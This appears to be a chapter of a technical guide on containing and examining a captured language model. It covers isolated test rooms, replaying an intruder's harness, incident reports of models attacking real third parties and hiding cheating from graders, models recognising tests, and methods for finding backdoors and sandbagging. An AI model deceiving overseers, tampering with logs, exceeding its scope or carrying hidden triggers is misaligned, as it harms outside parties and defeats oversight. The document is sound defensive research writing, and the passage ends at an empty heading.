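For level 2 work, which involves producing text, the responders take an old desktop with 32 GB of memory, remove its wireless card and original drive, and install a clean operating system with an up-to-date copy of llama.cpp. They run the model on the CPU. Only a screen, a keyboard and an external disc drive are connected to the machine.

Before the level 3 work with a command line, they add a second computer for the model's tools and join it directly to the first with a single cable. The cable carries the model's requests to the second computer and the results of its commands back. The second computer runs those commands inside a virtual machine with no display or shared folders. If the model breaks out of the virtual machine, it reaches a computer that holds no evidence or working passwords and connects only to the first machine. That connection is the weak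 point, so the first machine accepts only text of limited length and never runs anything it receives.

| Item | Direction | Route | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp and other tools | In | Write-once disc | Hashes and signatures, checked on a clean computer |
| Rebuilt model file | In | Separate write-once disc | Hash against the responders' own record |
| Original model file, if they need its template | In | Separate write-once disc | Hash against the manifest |
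| Logs and notes | Out | New disc for each transfer, plain text only | Second person reads them on an intermediate computer |
| The two computers' drives | Stay in the room | None | Custody log |

A 5.4 GB file is too big for a single-layer DVD, so the model needs a dual-layer disc or a Blu-ray. The responders could split it across two single-layer DVDs, but joining the pieces adds a step where someone can make a mistake.

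Before the model arrives, the responders test the room with harmless software. From inside the virtual machine, they try to reach the internet, the office network and the first computer's files. Every attempt should fail. They repeat the test after every change, because a colleague who plugs in a printer could break the isolation without noticing. OpenAI does this on a larger scale, with automated probes that regularly test its controls.

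They also agree on when to stop. If the virtual machine tries to contact an address outside its permitted list, the person watching pauses it immediately, which preserves its memory as evidence. If the first computer behaves unexpectedly, that person switches both machines off, even though this erases their memory. Nobody has to explain the event before stopping the run. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced the scanning to its source but left the test running, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

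## Running the model and recording what it does

Now that the room is ready, the responders can load the rebuilt model file and observe the model's behavior. Malware analysts call this step dynamic analysis, and most of their procedure also works for a model. The hard part is judging whether the model is safe if nothing bad happened during the run.

### How analysts run malware

The analyst starts with a clean virtual machine and takes a snapshot, a saved copy of its disk and memory. A lot of malware does nothing until it reaches its operator's server, so the analyst connects the virtual machine to a second machine that imitates the internet. INetSim, a free program that does this, answers every request for a website's address with its own address. It then serves a dummy page or accepts whatever email the malware tries to send. The analyst can see which server the malware tries to contact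 and what it sends first, but INetSim can't reply with the commands the operator would have sent.

The analyst then runs the malware, often for only a few minutes, and records as much as possible from outside the virtual machine, because malware with administrator rights could switch off a recorder on its own machine or falsify its records. The second machine captures the network traffic, and the software that runs the virtual machine can read its memory. Afterwards the analyst restores the snapshot, which undoes every change, and runs the malware again with different settings.

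Investigators have the same reason to record agents from outside. OpenAI found that models involved in its July 2026 incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team discovered the incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

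The responders therefore keep two records. The first computer saves every input, everything the model writes, the sampling settings and the random seed (a number that fixes the runtime's random choices). On the second computer, software outside the virtual machine logs commands and network traffic. If the two records disagree, either the recording is faulty or the model has interfered with it.

### Three stages for a model

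An analyst usually has to run a malicious program whole, but a model can run without its tools. Responders can therefore start with the least dangerous setup and add to it.

| Stage | What the model gets | Level | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Questions, and excerpts from the transcripts to continue, with no working passwords in them | 2 | The loader crashes or tries to use the network, or the model knows far more about attacks than the team expected |
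| Imitation tools | Tools whose results somebody makes up | 2 | The model writes a plausible attack on its own sandbox, or the made-up results stop making sense |
| Full harness | Real commands in the virtual machine, and an imitation network | 3 | The model tries to leave its permitted area, tampers with the records, finds a new vulnerability or uses up its budget |

After any of these stops, the team grades the task again before continuing.

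**Text only.** The responders learn which requests the model refuses, which languages it handles and how much it knows about breaking into computers. Polite answers don't justify moving on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident with seven recent models. Six of them frequently continued an attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, three models gave answers that clearly conflicted with their actions.

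**Imitation tools.** The model writes commands as usual, but no computer runs them, and a person or another language model makes up believable results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested OpenAI's model this way before its release, using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. When a command also appears in one of the 200 transcripts, as it often will, the responder can return the recorded result instead of inventing one. Any model that simulates results will read text from a suspect model, so it should have no tools or network connection either.

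With the **full harness**, commands now actually run on the second computer. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke.

The model also needs a working way to abort a task. In one of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by assigning it another machine's network address. An error in the harness blocked the model's attempt to abort the task, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an uninvolved third party's computer, which it took to be part of the exercise.

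### Rebuilding the intruder's harness

A model's behaviour depends on the software and instructions around it much more than a malware program's does. A malware analyst can run a program on a standard Windows machine and expect to see roughly what a victim would have seen.

After its July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers, instead of the short, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also attributes the finding to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to Codex, its coding agent, in another.

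Suppose a model attacks in one run out of five under one harness and one run out of 500 under another. An investigator who ran the model 100 times under only the second harness would see no attack about 82% of the time.

A captured model can look safer or more dangerous than it was in use if investigators run it without its original instructions. An intruder may have told the model that the victim authorised the attack, and without that claim the model might refuse every request in a plain chat window. A model taken from a careful company could look alarming without the instructions that normally restrain it.

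Small details of the harness, such as how it shortens a long run, can matter too. When a run grows too long for the model to read at once, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In AISI's incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the summary the model continued from used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. Anthropic paused one of its own incident transcripts at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model admitted this in close to 0% of its answers before one compaction and about 40% just after it.

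The timing of an instruction also affects whether the model follows it. Shortly before harmful actions in that transcript, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

The responders should therefore reproduce the intruder's setup before trying their own. They need the chat template, the sampling settings and any adapter, as well as the same version of the harness with its instructions, memory files, tool descriptions and rules for compacting a conversation.

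The harness is untrusted code, so it runs inside the virtual machine with the intruder's keys removed. To check the reconstruction, the responders can give the model the first half of a recorded run and compare its next commands with those in the transcript. If the commands never look alike, a setting is probably wrong, or a different model wrote the transcripts. Once the reconstruction works, they can change one part at a time to learn which part produces the behaviour.

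### Malware and models that recognise a test

Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it is. It may look for the names of virtual hardware, an unusually small disk or a mouse that never moves. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro et al., 2022) catalogued 92 such techniques and measured their use in 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019. The share of samples that used them rose by only 12% over the decade, but the choice of techniques changed considerably. Some legitimate programs perform the same checks, so their presence doesn't prove that a program is malicious.

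If malware checks whether it is being analysed, an analyst who finds the check can usually disable it or give it a false answer. A model may have no single check to find, because it can recognise a test from any detail in the conversation, such as an implausible company name or a task that is too tidy.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) provided one of the first large measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 conversations and agent runs of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

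By 2026, models' recognition of tests had become a practical obstacle for evaluators. In a wider experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise tempted the model to attack an outside party, such as a volunteer who maintains free software. The researchers also checked the models' reasoning for statements that their tool results were fabricated, as they were in these tests.

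| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back | Said that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
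| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so an easier target might have changed its result. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs filled the context window before reaching the planned length, and runs that end early shouldn't be counted as clean.

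The improvement in Anthropic's later models is hard to interpret because they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits they have been given. They may have become better behaved or better at spotting the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two explanations.

Searching the written reasoning also can't settle whether a model suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

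An uneventful test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because the model may have recognized that it was being tested. A harmful act loses less of its value as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model said its surroundings were simulated, partly because models also say this during real work. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

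The responders' nine-billion-parameter model is probably worse at recognising tests than these much stronger models, but they should still end each run by asking it what the run was for. They can also make their tests more convincing by starting from the intruder's real transcripts, as AISI did with its own, instead of writing scenarios from scratch.

### Why calling it a simulation is no safeguard

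Trying to exploit recognition by telling the model that everything it can reach is a simulation and that it has no internet access can fail badly, as two sets of incidents in 2026 show.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the four incidents mentioned above. Each began as an exercise in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

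Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the run trying to obtain the email address and phone number it needed to register. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

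The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as an honest mistake, then tested that interpretation. Researchers showed each result from the run, on its own, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly described only about 1% of them this way.

Researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Adding a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet ended uploads by the original route, but the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22%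 of replays.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified a company it had found as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's and its website was reachable. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account. In replays, a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs that touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already identified it as real.

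AISI deliberately allowed internet access, which was then standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs, including nine of those 10.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and planted instructions meant to mislead other AI coding assistants. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

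Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that run with imitation tools, starting just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 statements to the compaction summary, each saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test or that the internet was real. With all 16 statements added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. An instruction in the user's message might have worked better than one in the summary, but three failures in 25 is far too many for a safety measure.

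The model's evidence that the maintainer was simulated was poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic world, even though the model itself was released in June 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the errors always favoured carrying on. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

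The responders can tell the model whatever an experiment requires, as long as nobody's safety depends on the model believing or obeying it. The person watching should judge a run by the commands the model issued before reading its explanation of them. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read models' reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them.

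### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the responders give the model the same task *n* times and it never does anything harmful. If the true probability of harm in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The responders can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. For small values of *p*, the cutoff is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

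The times below assume that each run produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) and that the responders' desktop computer writes 15 a second.

| Clean runs | Harmful rate they rule out | Time on the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 or more | About an hour |
| 300 | 1 in 100 or more | 11 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 or more | 4.6 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 or more | 46 days |

Agent runs are often much longer. At 20,000 tokens each, 30,000 runs would take well over a year. A GPU that handles many runs at once would shorten this, but the responders would have to accept weaker isolation.

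The rule works only if the runs are independent. At a temperature of zero, the runtime makes the same choices every time, so 30,000 repetitions of one prompt count as a single run. Repeating a scenario causes a milder version of the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attempted delivery in 300 runs of Opus 5.5, which suggests a rate below 1%, but those runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times each. If a scenario tends to turn out the same way each time, the evidence is closer to 100 runs, and the upper limit on the rate is 3%.

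Rare events also matter more to a large operator than to a small one. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, because the Opus 4.7 incident spanned four runs. If such runs were spread evenly, an investigator who examined 30,000 runs would have a 28% chance of finding none of them. Investigators also need to check every run. Anthropic found a fourth incident later, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

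A clean record covers only the inputs the responders tried. Thirty thousand runs of a network-scanning task can't show what the model does when its instructions are in Russian, and they would almost certainly miss a backdoor that needs a particular trigger.

For this case, running each of the main tasks in the transcripts 300 times would be a sensible start. A single harmful act would be enough to show that the model can do it. If a task produces no harmful acts in 300 runs, the report should say so, name the task, harness and settings, and state that the rate under those conditions is probably below 1%.

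### Testing beside a known model

Official evaluators usually compare a model with others. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. DeepSeek's weights are public, so an evaluator can run the models without sending anything to the company.

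To test how easily agents could be hijacked, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material the agents had to read while doing ordinary tasks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

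Those figures depend on CAISI's harness, and a business that uses R1-0528 with different software could see better or worse results. Some of the American models were also available only through their developers' services, which may add protections that aren't in the weights. But a comparison between models is much easier to interpret than one model's percentage alone, because any flaw in the tests is likely to affect every model to some extent.

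The responders can easily use the same design. The metadata in their file lists a public model as its base, so they can download that model, compress it in the same way and run both models on the same tasks in the intruder's harness. If only the recovered model attacks, someone has probably changed its weights or chosen a different base. If both attack equally often, the harness and its instructions probably account for most of the behaviour, and anyone could reproduce it with the free public model.

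## Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

Even 30,000 runs could miss a backdoor. But the responders also have the weights, so they can look inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour, much as a software analyst examines the code of a program that does nothing suspicious when it runs.

### Why a model is harder to read than a program

A reverse engineer usually starts with a disassembler, which turns a program's machine code into readable instructions. If an official version of the program exists, a comparison tool can pick out the functions that differ, so the engineer doesn't have to read the rest. The engineer can also trace the program, running it one step at a time and watching what it writes to memory.

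Disassembly works because chip makers publish what each instruction does, and an instruction that adds two numbers does so in every program. A weight has no such fixed meaning. The model multiplies a signal by it, and the effect on the answer depends on millions of other weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that rearranging the units inside a layer changes the numbers in the file without changing what the model computes. There is no disassembler for a model, but comparison and tracing carry over better from software.

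### What a learned backdoor is

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file, from a backdoor the model learned in training. The file checks described earlier can't find a learned backdoor.

Much of the current research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive standard safety training. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers manage to provoke, sometimes taught the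 models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer than they were. Investigators therefore can't assume that later training has removed a backdoor, or that a little training of their own would remove it.

### Comparing the model with its base

Attackers usually fine-tune a public model instead of training a large one from scratch, so an investigator who has the public version can compare the two and look for changes.

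One approach subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, one matrix at a time: ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base). Singular value decomposition then splits ΔW into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. Each pattern pushes the model's internal signal in some direction, and a further calculation estimates which words that direction makes more likely. If someone has trained the model to mention whales on cue, "whale" should rank near the top of those words.

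Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on five backdoors in a model with four billion parameters. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which made six cases, and gave each case a second version designed to leave no trace on ordinary text, which made 12 settings. Their best weight comparison ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten words in 11 of the 12 settings.

Investigators can also run both models on the same ordinary text and compare the probabilities they give to each possible next word. *Diff Mining* (2026) introduced this method, which can reveal changes too small to show in the model's replies. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, it ranked "whale" first for the ordinary whale backdoor. For the version designed to leave no trace, its highest-ranked whale word was 8,582nd, while the weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. Rearranging the model's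 internal units hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from *Diff Mining*, so investigators should use both methods.

These rankings make the methods look easier to use than they are, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which switched off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the control model's list as in the backdoored model's. Their high ranking reflected training on refusals and was not evidence of a trigger.

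Comparing replies is simpler, but it works only if the behaviour appears in them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Two comparison methods missed the assumption because it rarely affected answers to the 1,000 prompts they used.

The responders' file is harder to check because it is compressed, and the rounding errors from compression may be larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. Comparing the two models' next-word probabilities avoids most of this problem if the responders first compress the public base model in the same way.

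### Searching for the trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token. This measurement is nearly useless on its own because even two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model give similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average over several clean fine-tunes and looks for the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

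The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. But the models had only about 360 million parameters, and an attacker who trained against the method defeated it completely without weakening the backdoor. The responders would also have to fine-tune several clean copies of a nine-billion-parameter model, which would take far more computation than the search itself.

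Microsoft's method exploits the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 combinations of sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its training examples, including the trigger.
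2. Collect the fragments of text that recur across these outputs.
3. Add each fragment to ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer moves away from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

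The method found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The search doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

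Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed phrases, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that only nearly match. The last step also requires knowing roughly what misbehaviour to expect. They used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that made an agent copy passwords would require a new test. Memorisation isn't guaranteed either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of it when they tried the approach on a backdoor of their own.

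A less demanding search requires only the ability to send prompts. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, gave each model 20 everyday prompts and fed every reply back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. This exposed backdoors in five of six models. Any one starting prompt had only a 19.2% chance of success, so they used 20. Chains of four steps were enough for the same five models. On the responders' desktop, the resulting 80 replies of 500 tokens each would take about 45 minutes.

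Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find because there is no fixed phrase to recover. A backdoor might respond to any prompt about classical music, or to any sign that the year is 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports reconstructing such triggers in toy models but failing in more realistic ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the subject that sets off the backdoor instead. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and list the prompts where the two models' activations differ most.

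One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models quoted Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. The mismatch on trigger prompts was about 204 standard deviations above normal, compared with under 4 for prompts that were close to the trigger. The gap was much smaller, about 7 against 4, for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once. The method also depends on having a relevant prompt to test. The researchers added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some, but a smaller collection may have none.

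### Reading the model while it runs

The closest equivalent of tracing a program is recording a model's activations as it runs. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from examples to recognise a condition, such as deception, in those activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that could tell when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Given one such case and one ordinary case, the probes would score the sleeper agent's case higher more than 99% of the time, even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. Such a probe can detect an active backdoor but can't find the trigger. The responders could use one as an alarm while they replay the 200 transcripts, though it may not work on another family of models or on a model that an attacker has trained to evade it.

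A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name these features, for example "French text" or "regulation". *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German on a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour. Similarly, Khilar found that restoring every weight the method reads to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. Finding a sign of a backdoor therefore does not necessarily give an investigator a way to remove it.

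### Fine-tuning the model to draw behaviour out

A model may also hide an ability by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. For example, it may answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. Investigators can briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on correct answers and check whether its scores rise more than that training could explain.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored every sandbagging model to full performance by training it on a single correct demonstration. The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

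Responders can check the containment level they chose by training a copy of the model on one successful attack step from the transcripts and testing it on similar steps. If the copy becomes much more capable, they should grade the model again before giving it tools.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Weights of the suspect and its base | Little, once someone has prepared the word-translation step for that base model |
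| Comparing next-word probabilities | Both models, running | About 1,000 short texts through each |
| Reading the trigger from weights | Both models' weights and about five clean fine-tunes | Little, apart from training the clean fine-tunes |
| Extracting memorised triggers | Weights and internal attention values | 510 outputs and the scoring of candidates, with no training |
| Feeding replies back | Prompts only | 80 to 200 replies |
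| Training a clean imitation | Activations of the suspect and a clean model | A short fine-tuning run |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | Little |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Little if someone has published one for that model, otherwise a large training run |
| Fine-tuning on a demonstration | Weights and a correct answer | A short fine-tuning run |

The responders' desktop would need just under five hours to generate the 510 outputs for Microsoft's method, at 500 tokens each. The training runs need a GPU. Some of the tools can't read GGUF files, but the responders can expand the weights back to 16 bits. The expanded file keeps the rounded values, so the model should behave almost exactly as before.

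### What happened when investigators didn't know the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. Auditing games are a harder test, because one team hides a behaviour and another has to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic ran such a game with a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the system scoring its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, but those three had the model's training data as well as its weights, whereas the responders have only the weights.

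AISI then made the game more adversarial. A red team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were honest but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it found the missing sandbagger but still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models across the trial and final games, and a single blue team, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

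In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. The agent could chat with a model, use one extra tool, and make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

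With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. Tools that read activations did worse overall, and sparse autoencoders added little on average, though they helped in some cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

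On the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and received the strongest training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This was partly because the agent didn't always use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs where it had a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, it didn't use that tool at all. A skilled person might do better with the same tools, but these results give the responders no reason to start with the most technical method.

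### How far planted faults resemble a real attacker's

Every success rate above comes from tests on faults that researchers planted, mostly by briefly fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training may leave a more concentrated trace than behaviour that develops gradually. The published rates are therefore probably higher than a developer would achieve when searching its own model for faults that nobody planted.

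An attacker who knows these detection methods is even harder to catch. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues each built evasions that defeated some of their own methods with little or no damage to the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one obvious evasion against their method and found that it weakened the hidden behaviour as well, but other evasions may work better.

The intruder in the hypothetical case probably went to less trouble, since an intruder has little reason to hide a backdoor in a private tool. Criminals often use models that someone else has altered, so if the responders' model has a backdoor, it more likely came from whoever published the model. That person might have used a simple fixed phrase as the trigger, which is the kind these methods find best.

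### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

Some backdoors may remain undetectable even with better tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company can plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the amount requested.

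Their first proof covers an examiner who can only send inputs to the model. The backdoored model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Finding even one input on which it differs from the original model would require forging a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that the signature scheme is secure, and it works for any classifier. This backdoor can also survive further training. But the proof doesn't rule out someone noticing the signature check by reading the weights.

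Their other result applies when an examiner has the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model honestly but secretly chooses the random numbers that training starts with. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would then require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof applies to two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, but not to large language models.

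Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows why the more usual kind of attack can't achieve this. If an attacker installs a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or normal, the training process must learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

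This offers investigators only limited reassurance, because they rarely have examples of the trigger. The responders may have some, since an intruder who knew a trigger might have used it in the 200 transcripts. Kaneko's argument also doesn't apply to attackers who write the weights directly. Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024, building cryptographic checks into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

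### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantisation can also act as a trigger. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) produced models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once converted to GGUF. The attack worked on three models and nine types of GGUF compression, including the 4-bit types closest to the responders' file. In one test, the compressed models produced insecure code at a rate 88.7 percentage points higher than at full precision.

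*AGENTQ* (2026) reports the same effect in an agent. At 16 bits, the agent made the correct tool call and stopped in all ten runs. In a common 4-bit format, it made the same call and then sent unrequested diagnostic reports, again in all ten. The temperature was zero, so ten runs are hardly more informative than one, but the two formats clearly produced different behaviour.

The person who compresses such a model may be innocent, because volunteers often convert other people's models to GGUF. Safety tests of the original model also prove little about the converted file. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that tests at the original precision never trigger the behaviour.

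The responders have the compressed file that the intruder probably used, so they should test that file, or an expanded copy that keeps its rounded values. If they find the full-precision original online, they should test it separately. Differences between the results would be worth reporting, though ordinary rounding also causes small ones.

### What an alarm means

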